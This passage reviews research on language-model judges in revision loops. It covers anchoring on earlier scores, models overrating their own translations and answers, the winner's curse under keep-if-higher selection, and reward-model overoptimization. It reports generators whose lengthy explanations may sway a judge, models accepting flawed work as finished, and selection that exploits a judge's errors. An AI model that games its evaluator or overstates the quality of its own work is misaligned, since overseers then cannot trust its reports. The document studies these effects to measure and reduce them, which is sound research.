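Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found a similar bias in a much simpler task. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In most versions, the second prompt also included advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Without advice, its confidence matched its accuracy when the first answer was hidden, but was about 21 percentage points too high when the first answer was visible.

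The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Author labels had only a weak effect on code ratings, but Khullar and colleagues added those labels to work in a user turn, where there was little bias to remove. Labels may therefore be able to remove existing bias without being able to create it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports a much larger effect of position. Tsui put the same error, sometimes one as plain as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. On average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the rate of correct answers was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's reply.

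This figure probably overstates the problem for a judge, because Tsui did not ask the models to assess anything, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%. Models may also handle planted errors differently from natural ones. When Tsui moved errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

A conversation can also lead a model to abandon its earlier answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them a rival answer either as a reply from the user or side by side with the original. The models accepted the rival answer more often when it came as a user's reply. They were also more likely to accept it when it came with detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. In a revision loop, a generator that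 explains its changes at length might therefore persuade the judge to drop a valid criticism, although nobody has tested this.

### Why anchoring cannot start the rise

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that judges gave lower ratings after seeing a low previous score. With 4 out of 5 as the pass mark, the share of passing ratings for the same texts fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1. Ratings in code review barely changed. In a test with GPT-4.1 on one summary, a warning to ignore the earlier score did not reduce the effect, and step-by-step reasoning increased the drop in its rating from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

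The researchers tested only previous scores below the pass mark, because in the system they had in mind, accepted texts do not return for review. In a revision loop, however, high previous scores are normal after a few rounds. A separate experiment suggests that a wrong earlier verdict can also mislead a judge, even when it is not a low score. GPT-4.1 classified 219 marketing messages by whether they complied with the rules, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt included a wrong label as the previous verdict. A high earlier score might well raise later ratings in the same way.

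Even so, anchoring alone could not start a rise. Let $F_t$ be the score that the judge would give the current text in a fresh conversation. Suppose that the in-loop judge mixes this with its previous score, using a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$J_t = (1-w)F_t + wJ_{t-1}, \qquad J_0 = F_0$$

Every in-loop score is then a weighted average of the fresh scores so far, so it can never exceed the highest of them. If $w$ is 0.5 and the fresh scores are 6, 7, 7 and 6, the in-loop scores are 6, 6.5, 6.75 and 6.375. The in-loop scores lag behind both the improvement and the later decline, so the last one is 0.375 points too high.

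In the GPT-3.5 essay runs, the in-loop scores rose above the fresh ones. Anchoring may have helped keep them high, but something else must have raised them.

The equation also only roughly describes what Kapetanovic and colleagues observed. On the summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27 points. On a piece of creative writing, the note with the earlier score lowered the rating, but the size of that score made almost no difference.

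### Credit for a revision that follows advice

Telling a judge only that a text is a revision seems to have little effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a version of the prompt with that label but no score. With the label, GPT-4.1's average rating of the piece of creative writing fell from 5.0 to 4.8. Of 222 messages that an earlier classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without the label and 23.0% with it.

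In *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), six judge models scored improved answers to 500 questions, seeing either the answer alone or the answer with the history of how it had changed.

| Judge | Improved answer alone | With its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
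| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

Four judges gave slightly higher scores with the history and two gave lower ones, and the six changes average almost exactly zero. Ye and colleagues nevertheless write that refined answers consistently scored higher. Their summary measure, an error rate, ignores the direction of the change, so it counts a drop in scores as bias in the same way as a rise.

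These histories also lack the judge's own advice, which is the part that matters most in a revision loop. A direct test would give the judge the same revised essay with either the comments it made on the previous draft or equally long comments that the revision ignores. A higher score with the real comments would mean that the judge gives credit for following its advice.

Some of that credit might be deserved. A draft that follows good advice should be better, and the history may help the judge detect an improvement it would otherwise miss. If so, human readers should also rate the draft higher, but in the later rounds of the GPT-3.5 essay runs they mostly did not.

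### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the history is the problem, one remedy is to start a new conversation for each review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by measuring how well a model found errors, rather than how it scored the work. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and asked the same model to find them under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reported errors that match planted ones (precision) with the share of planted errors found (recall).

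| Review | What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the task | The work and the original prompt | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant across all the runs. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that a fresh session also beat a single review in the same session, but withdrew this in the corrected version after excluding a run whose results may not have been genuine model output. The comparison is also complicated because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and the fresh ones were in English.

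The bottom row is the closest to a revision loop, where the judge can see its own earlier review when it returns to the work. In Song's experiment, precision was 26.2% for the single review and 21.0% for the second. A false report does little harm if a person reads it and moves on, but in a revision loop it becomes an instruction to the generator.

A fresh judge can also have too little information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes experiments in which the judge lacked the source material or the task's requirements, and each round of its feedback made the system worse. A judge that had the user's request but not the requirements stated elsewhere did nearly as much damage. Restoring the missing information helped with some judges but not others. It therefore makes sense to give a fresh judge the task, the requirements and any sources, but not the old drafts, comments and scores.

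Even a well-informed judge may not prevent all the harm. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* attributes the damage partly to wrong reports and partly to the pressure to revise. On one set of questions, performance fell by 0.037 when the model revised with feedback from a judge that lacked the source, and by 0.030 when it revised without any report. The two losses were not distinguishable in the experiment, so revision alone may have caused most of the harm on those questions.

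## Translations, word lists and maths problems refined over ten rounds

In the essay experiment, most of the inflation disappeared when the judge could not see the earlier conversation, but scores can also inflate when the judge has no history. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six language models revise their own work for up to ten rounds, giving each model only its latest draft and latest feedback. They appear to have been the first to measure how a model's overrating of its own output grows from round to round. The models gave their revised translations higher and higher scores, while an automatic metric and a human annotator found no improvement. All six models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE) are now old, and research on newer ones has found better results from revision, at least for style.

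### Three tasks and a rule for keeping revisions

For the translation task, the researchers had language models translate 100 sentences from each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo) into English. They avoided pairs such as Chinese to English because GPT-4 was already close to human level there and had little room to improve.

The model listed the errors it found in its translation, with the location, type and severity of each, and the score was calculated from this list. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5. A translation with no listed errors scored 0, and the lowest possible score was −25. The score therefore rose whenever the model listed fewer errors, whether it had fixed them or failed to notice them.

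In the second task, the model had to write a short text containing every word on a list of about 30, such as "priest", "cupcake", "rink" and "plaster". It then named any words that were missing. The third task was a set of 100 competition maths problems. Both tasks used scores of 1 or 0, and a program can check both exactly by searching the text for each word or comparing the final answer with the key.

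A revision replaced the current version only if the model scored it higher, so the surviving version's score could never fall. Some of the rise may have come from scores that were too high by chance.

### The size and symmetry of a model's errors

Let $\hat\theta_i$ be the score a model gives its own output $i$, and $\theta_i$ the true score of that output. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the average difference:

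$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected score, the average over repeated scorings. A positive bias means the model overrates its work. The bias is the gap between judge and readers defined earlier, so score inflation after $t$ rounds is the bias after $t$ rounds minus the bias at the start.

An average can hide errors that cancel out. The researchers therefore added a second measure, distance skewness, which tests whether the differences are spread evenly around zero:

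$$\text{dSkew} = 1-\frac{D}{S}$$

Let $x_i$ be the difference for text $i$. The skewness is $1-D/S$, where $D$ is the sum of $|x_i-x_j|$ over every ordered pair of texts, including each text paired with itself, and $S$ is the sum of $|x_i+x_j|$ over the same pairs. If a model overrates one text by 1 point and another by 3, $D$ is $0+2+2+0=4$ and $S$ is $2+4+4+6=16$, so the skewness is $1-4/16=0.75$. If the differences are −2 and 2, $D$ and $S$ are both 8 and the skewness is 0. A model that overrates three texts by 1 point and underrates a fourth by 3 has a bias of 0 but a skewness of 1/3, so skewness can reveal a lopsided pattern even when the average difference is 0.

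Distance skewness is harder to interpret than bias. Multiplying every difference by ten leaves it unchanged, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when all the differences are the same nonzero number. A judge that is always lenient by the same amount would therefore get the worst possible value, even though constant leniency is harmless in a revision loop.

### A sentence about diabetic mice

In the reference translation, one Yoruba sentence quotes a man saying that his group now has four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated the sentence and then revised its translation twice.

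| Version | Main part of GPT-4's translation | Human score | GPT-4's score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| First revision | "we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 | 2 |
| Second revision | "we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 | 11 |

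The first translation turns an age into a number of animals, replaces mice with rats and reverses the medical result. All three mistakes remain after both revisions. The last version is almost the same as the first, but replaces "without diabetes" with "non-diabetic", "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated". Yet GPT-4 found 11 points' worth of errors in the first version and none in the last.

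One example cannot show whether the new wording changed GPT-4's assessment or GPT-4 missed the errors by chance the third time. Either way, no later version can score higher than 0, so the rule for keeping revisions keeps the wrong translation in place for the rest of the run.

### The human check after ten rounds

For each of three models, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from before revision and 50 from after ten rounds, using the same error scheme as the models. The last column shows inflation, calculated from the average scores with the report's formula.

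| Model | Human score, start to end | Model's own score, start to end | Published bias, start to end | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 to −15.1 | −6.92 to −0.52 | 8.06 to 14.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 to −21.9 | −2.61 to −0.03 | 19.6 to 21.9 | 2.3 |
| Gemini | −17.3 to −18.3 | −8.92 to −0.72 | 9.62 to 17.6 | 9.2 |

(Gemini's published starting bias does not match its average scores, which give about 8.4. With the published figure, its inflation would be 8.0.)

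By the tenth round, the models listed almost no errors in translations where the human annotator still deducted the equivalent of at least three major errors. The annotator's scores had barely changed for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and had fallen by a point for Gemini.

GPT-3.5 had the largest bias but the smallest inflation. It scored its first translations so generously that its scores could rise by only 2.61 points. The final biases are also a limited measure of how the models judge, because when a model's own score is close to 0, its bias is roughly the number of points that the annotator deducted. GPT-4 ended with the smallest bias of the three because its translations were the best, even though its judging had become almost as uncritical as GPT-3.5's.

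For the other three languages, the researchers used BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and predicts how people would rate it. Averaged over the four languages, bias grew for all six models.

### Missing words and wrong answers

Revision helped with the word lists. GPT-4 included every listed word in about 40% of its first drafts. GPT-3.5 did so in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its texts by the fifth round. Neither model made much progress after that. Their own estimates of how many texts were complete became inflated, rising much faster than the true figures.

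When texts are scored 1 or 0, bias is the share that the model passes minus the share that are complete. For example, if a model passed 70% of its texts but only 50% were complete, the bias would be 0.2. GPT-4 started with a higher bias than the two weaker models. Xu and colleagues explain that GPT-4's drafts lacked only a few words, which were hard to spot, whereas GPT-3.5's drafts had large gaps that it could easily identify. GPT-3.5's bias rose sharply once its drafts improved.

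This suggests that scores can inflate even when a model doesn't prefer its own writing. Revision removes the omissions that the model can detect and leaves the rest, so the model passes a growing number of incomplete texts. This explanation fits the Yoruba translations less well, because removing the detectable errors there should have raised the human score at least a little.

In mathematics, bias and skewness also rose over the rounds for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Xu and colleagues then used a vote instead of the model's evaluation. The model solved each problem ten more times, and the most common answer replaced its current answer if the two differed. A solution scored 1 if it matched the most common answer.

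Bias rose here too, but the procedure makes this likely. Once the most common answer has been chosen, the next vote will probably agree with it, whether or not it is right. The score therefore measures the model's consistency, and bias increases unless accuracy improves as much as the score.

### Larger models and feedback based on the reference

Xu and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaMA2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on the Yoruba translations. The largest model's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the other two kept growing. They conclude that larger models are more resistant to self-bias and can assess their own work more accurately. But the largest model may have ended with a smaller bias because it translated better, as GPT-4 did, and comparing three models from one family isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

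The researchers got a larger change by replacing self-feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a separate model that marks translation errors and had access to the reference translation. The feedback gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. Over five rounds, BLEURT scores rose for all three models, and bias stayed below the level it reached with self-feedback.

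With this help, GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice. Its first revision described mice that "were diabetic", and the human score rose from −11 to −2. Its second restored their age and scored −1. GPT-4 could evidently repair the translation once it was told where the problems were. Madaan and colleagues had similarly traced most of their failures to bad feedback.

The gain is probably somewhat exaggerated, because InstructScore, BLEURT and the human annotator all worked from the same reference. Such feedback can pull a translation towards the reference's wording even where the original wording was acceptable. For example, GPT-4 changed "At this point", which was not wrong, to "now", the word used in the reference. But the revision also corrected a real error by changing a sentence about animals that developed diabetes into one about animals that recovered from it. In practice, anyone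 who already has a reference translation has little need for another one.

### How much the Yoruba result can support

One person did the human check, so nobody can tell how far a second annotator would have agreed. Xu and colleagues give a total annotation time of six hours, which leaves an average of at most 72 seconds for each of the 300 translations checked. They report no standard errors. If the change in a sentence's human score had a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented figure), the standard error for 50 sentences would be about 0.85 points, and a real improvement of a point or more could easily go unnoticed. An error of that size would not explain the rises of 6 and 8 points in GPT-4's and Gemini's own scores, but it makes the smaller inflation for GPT-3.5 less certain.

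A bigger problem is that the annotator and the models had different information. The annotator compared each translation with the reference, while the models had only the Yoruba original, which they understood poorly. A model that does not understand the source cannot detect that "four rats" is a mistake. It would overrate the translation no matter who had written it, and the definition of self-bias does not distinguish this from favouritism. The growth of bias in the main experiment is therefore not evidence of favouritism. Xu and colleagues do have some evidence of it, since GPT-4 and Gemini underrated another system's translations until the two models had paraphrased them.

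BLEURT scores run roughly from 0 to 1, so the researchers had to convert them to the scale from −25 to 0. They used 28,125 translations that people had rated for a 2022 competition and matched the two sets of scores by rank. For example, a translation at the 30th percentile on BLEURT received the human score at the 30th percentile. This keeps the translations in the same order, but it adds the assumption that a given BLEURT score indicates the same quality for Yoruba or Igbo as it did in the competition.

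A reference-based metric can also miss improvements that readers notice. In *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 revise translations between widely used languages for up to four rounds. They gave the model the source and the previous translation and simply asked for a better one. On German to English, BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference, fell from 30.90 to 23.14. When GPT-3.5 revised translations by other systems and by people, BLEU sometimes fell by a third or more.

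In samples of 50 from each of four translation directions, native speakers found the revised versions more fluent and natural than the originals, even though BLEU had fallen sharply. For English to Chinese and Chinese to English, where the evaluators could also read the source, they preferred the revised versions for overall quality too. Chen and colleagues conclude that the drop in BLEU reflected different wording rather than worse translation.

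This is a good reason to distrust word overlap as the independent measure, but it does not overturn the Yoruba result. BLEURT depends less on exact wording than BLEU does, and Xu's annotator also found no gain. The readers in the 2023 experiment compared only the first revision with the original, in languages in which GPT-3.5 was strong, so they could not have detected damage in later rounds. Access to the source text also mattered. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly paraphrased its translations without it, its scores fell on every automatic metric as the meaning drifted.

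### Later tests of revised translations

A much larger human evaluation leaves little doubt that newer models can improve their own translations. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on literary translation in seven language pairs, with up to four rounds of revision. Professional translators then assessed more than a million translated words from four models. The table shows how scores changed when models were asked for a better translation without being asked for criticism first.

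| Model | Error-based score | Overall impression | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | +2.0 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | +3.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | +1.3 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.7 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |

Every model's overall score improved, but accuracy fell for three of the four. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had by far the worst first translations and so the most mistakes to fix. As with the essays, the overall score alone would not show the drop in accuracy.

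Scores also rose when the models listed errors before revising, as in Xu's loop. GPT-5.2 gained 5.5 points, almost as much as with the simpler prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 gained 1.7. The errors they listed overlapped little in detail with those identified by a separate judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models could apparently improve a translation without reliably identifying what was wrong with it.

Claude's scores did not inflate in this experiment. They were much higher than the translators' scores at the start (90.0 out of 100 against 44.8 for GPT-5.2's first translations), but after four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision, they had risen by less than the translators' for all four models (by 2.0 points for GPT-5.2, for example). The two scales may not be equivalent. Claude also neither wrote the translations nor guided the revisions, so the results don't show how GPT-5.2 would have scored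 itself.

Tan and colleagues also looked for signs that the models find and correct errors as a human editor would. They found no connection between the words a model had been unsure of and the words it later changed. DeepSeek-V3 assigned its revised translations a higher probability when it considered the translated text alone, but a lower probability as translations of the source. The revisions apparently made the text read more naturally but match the original somewhat less closely.

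A weak model could also make good translations worse. When Qwen2.5-14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, the score Claude gave them fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in the first round. When DeepSeek-V3 revised Qwen2.5-14B's translations instead, the score rose from 64.8 to 83.1. The reviser's ability therefore matters a great deal, and the Yoruba experiment used models that were weak in Yoruba as both translators and judges.

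Most of the benefit seems to come early. In *Please Translate Again*, Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash retranslate the same texts up to three times. Scores on automatic metrics rose after the first retranslation, but later ones added little and sometimes lowered Gemini's scores. The study included no human ratings.

Newer models still favour their own translations. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write test sentences, translate them and rank all three models' translations. The sentences were in languages with little digital text, such as Bemba and Aymara, and on average each model ranked itself first. The study measured this preference relative to the other two models' rankings and involved no revision, so it does not show whether the preference would grow over ten rounds.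 The researchers add that self-bias is hard to measure in widely used languages because all the translations score nearly perfectly.

### Revision beyond translation

Scientific abstracts are an easier test than Yoruba because the model understands the text it is revising. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts for ten rounds without a judge. With randomness in its word choice turned off, the model changed about 6% of the text in the first round. After an average of 2.6 rounds, it returned its input unchanged.

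Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for 10 of the abstracts, and chose the tenth every time. The average conciseness score it gave rose from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5 in the first round and to 5.0 by the tenth, although most of the editing happened at the start. Without human ratings, it is impossible to tell whether a few small later edits made a large difference or Gemini's score rose by more than the text improved.

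*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test with a stricter standard. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against the problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models had up to five turns, counting the first answer, and could stop revising once they rated their answer good enough.

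| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After feedback on unmet criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Across all 34 models, self-refinement changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Most models stopped around the third or fourth turn, even though the best of them was still failing more than two thirds of the problems. They accepted work that needed more revision, as GPT-4 did when it gave a wrong translation a score of 0. The pass rate may understate progress, however, because an answer that improves from meeting five of ten criteria to meeting nine still fails.

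There were some clear exceptions. Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points on law problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0. GPT-5 refined its answers poorly in law but did better in mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench but improved substantially on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition where it already did fairly well.

The very high pass rates in the last column need more caution. GPT-4.1's verdicts both guided the models' revisions and determined the final scores, so the pass rates are in-loop scores, not an independent measure. They show that models can satisfy a checker that lists the unmet criteria, but not that a human expert would find 98% of the answers correct.

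Lee and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without telling it which criteria it had failed. Its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and they conclude that the main obstacle is identifying what to fix. That fits the Yoruba sentence, which GPT-4 corrected as soon as it was told where the errors were. But for most of the problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer, so a criterion may reveal part of the solution. Some of Gemini's improvement could come from seeing parts of the answer rather than from finding its own mistakes.

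## How keeping the best-scored version raises the score

The keep-if-higher rule in the Yoruba translation loop can inflate scores even when the judge isn't biased toward its own model's work, as long as the judge sometimes makes mistakes. The highest-scored draft is probably better than average, but the judge probably also overrated it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

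### The best of eight drafts

Suppose a generator writes $k$ letters about the broken boiler, and a judge scores each once. Let each score be $J = Q + E$, where $Q$ is the letter's quality and $E$ is the judge's error. Assume $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_q$ and $V_e$. We measure both from their averages, so any constant leniency by the judge doesn't affect the results and a typical letter has $Q = 0$ and $E = 0$. The standard deviation of the scores is $S = \sqrt{V_q + V_e}$.

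Let $m$ be the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top letter's expected score is $mS$. For normal variables, the expected quality of a letter with a known score is the fraction $V_q/S^2$ of that score, and the rest is error. The top letter therefore has

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{top}}] = \frac{mV_q}{S}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[E_{\text{top}}] = \frac{mV_e}{S}$$

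The second term is the score inflation, because an unselected letter has an expected error of zero. For eight letters, $m$ is about 1.42, which gives these results.

| Eight letters (variances invented) | Rise in score | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and error vary equally ($V_q = 1$, $V_e = 1$) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Letters nearly equal in quality ($V_q = 0.1$, $V_e = 1$) | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
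| Judge nearly exact ($V_q = 1$, $V_e = 0.1$) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

A revision loop that keeps a new version only if it scores higher ends with the highest-scoring version it has tried, so running it on a first draft and seven revisions is like picking the best-scored of eight drafts. The formula is only approximate here because each revision builds on an earlier draft. Successive drafts also tend to be similar in quality, which puts many loops closer to the second row than the first.

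The formula does not depend on where the errors come from. If they are random, scoring the winner again removes the inflation on average. But if the judge consistently overrates formal phrasing, a second score from the same model will include the same error, even in a fresh conversation.

Selection cannot explain the inflation in the college essays, however. That loop passed on every revision, including those with lower scores.

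### Translations chosen without revision

Xu and colleagues also tested selection without revision. They had three open models each write up to 32 translations of the same Yoruba sentence and score them all. The table shows the bias, again measured against converted BLEURT scores.

| Translations to choose from | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
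| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

The first row measures only leniency, because with one translation there is nothing to select. Subtracting it from the last row leaves an inflation of about 12 points for LLaMA2-7B, 6 for Mixtral and 4 for DeepSeekMoE.

Xu and colleagues conclude that selection amplifies a model's bias towards its own output. But the formula predicts a rise in the score for any judge that makes errors, and in their study the same model always wrote and scored the translations. To show that favouritism added to the inflation, they would need to have a second model choose from the same translations.

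The figures do not follow the formula closely. Mixtral's bias fell at first, perhaps by chance. LLaMA2-7B's bias almost stopped growing after eight translations, probably because the translations it rated highest were already close to the maximum score of 0.

### Selection without a language-model judge

The clearest evidence that selection alone can inflate scores comes from a loop with no language-model judge. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for a task. In each generation, the model proposed four new versions. A program counted how many test questions the model answered correctly with each version, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher. The loop reused the same test questions for 20 generations. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 other questions as an independent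 check.

With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on the 600 questions, compared with 1 to 5 points above with 256. After subtracting the gap at the start, inflation in the second half of the runs averaged 13.6 points with 16 questions and 1.7 with 256. Fixed rules decided whether each answer was right, so some instructions scored higher because they happened to suit the 16 questions, not because they exploited a judge's preferences.

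The gain in real accuracy varied by task. When sorting questions by type, the smaller of two Qwen models gained 13.7 points of real accuracy with 16 test questions and 24.2 with 256. When sorting bank customers' requests, its score on the 16 test questions rose by 12.5 points, but its real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

These loops selected instructions, not revised texts, so the inflation may differ in size for essays or letters. They also averaged scores over 16 questions, whereas many revision loops accept a draft based on a single score.

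A lucky score can also block later improvements, because a better version must beat the inflated score to replace the current one. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Lock-in is consistent with their finding that scores overstated the gains from later accepted changes by less than the fresh-test formula predicted, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

The study also tested stricter rules for accepting a change, such as choosing a version on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half, but none reliably improved the final accuracy. Testing the first and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used gave a better estimate of progress. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical real gain.

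### How much of the possible gain a judge finds

A perfect judge would always choose the best draft, for an average gain of $m\sqrt{V_q}$. Dividing the real gain from the formula by this amount gives

$$\frac{mV_q/S}{m\sqrt{V_q}} = \frac{\sqrt{V_q}}{S}$$

The correlation between the judge's scores and quality is 0.71 in the first row of the table of letters, so keeping the draft the judge scores highest achieves 71% of the possible gain. The correlation must be measured among drafts for the same task, because the judge chooses between those drafts.

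Many tests of judges report a different correlation, calculated over responses to many tasks at once. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that this can be misleading. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the responses, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given. That response was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5 could often identify which prompts had produced good responses overall, but this doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt.

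Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation across prompts | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the formula predicts, although the scores are not normally distributed. The reference scores came with the data set, and Landesberg acknowledges that they are only a stand-in for true quality.

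Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied in about 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two responses directly, its choices captured 61.2% of the possible gain, compared with 21.1% from separate scores on the same pairs. But direct comparisons did worse than separate scores for choosing among four responses under a strict budget.

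Most of the responses came from different models or differently prompted ones, so they probably varied more than successive drafts of one letter. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg drew all the responses from one generator and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. Selecting responses by the judge's scores achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain, even though the judge's correlation across prompts was 0.70. The pilot was too small to give a reliable figure, but the result fits the second row of the table of letters, where nearly all of the rise was inflation.

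### When selection makes the text worse

In the model with normally distributed errors, choosing from more versions always raises the expected quality of the version kept, although its score rises faster, so a fall in quality must have another cause.

The judge's errors may have heavy tails, meaning that a few drafts get enormous undeserved scores. A large pool almost always contains such a draft, so the winner's quality falls back towards the average. If the errors are independent of quality, it cannot fall below the average, because a better draft is still at least as likely to win as a worse one.

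The winner can be worse than average only if the judge tends to overrate the worse drafts. Suppose the letters differ only in how many unnecessary sentences they contain, and each unnecessary sentence adds a point to the judge's score and takes half a point off the readers' rating. The judge then always chooses the worst letter. In general, if $C$ is the covariance between quality and error, the quality term becomes $m(V_q + C)/S$, where $S$ is still the standard deviation of the scores, so selection lowers quality when $C$ is below $-V_q$.

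Researchers saw quality rise and then fall under selection before revision loops became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, generated many answers to each prompt and chose the one that a small reward model scored highest. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which answer people will prefer. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they treated a larger reward model as the truth and trained the small ones on its preferences. The "true" score of the chosen answers followed

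$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers to choose from and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

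They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even though adding sentences improves an answer only at first and then makes it worse.

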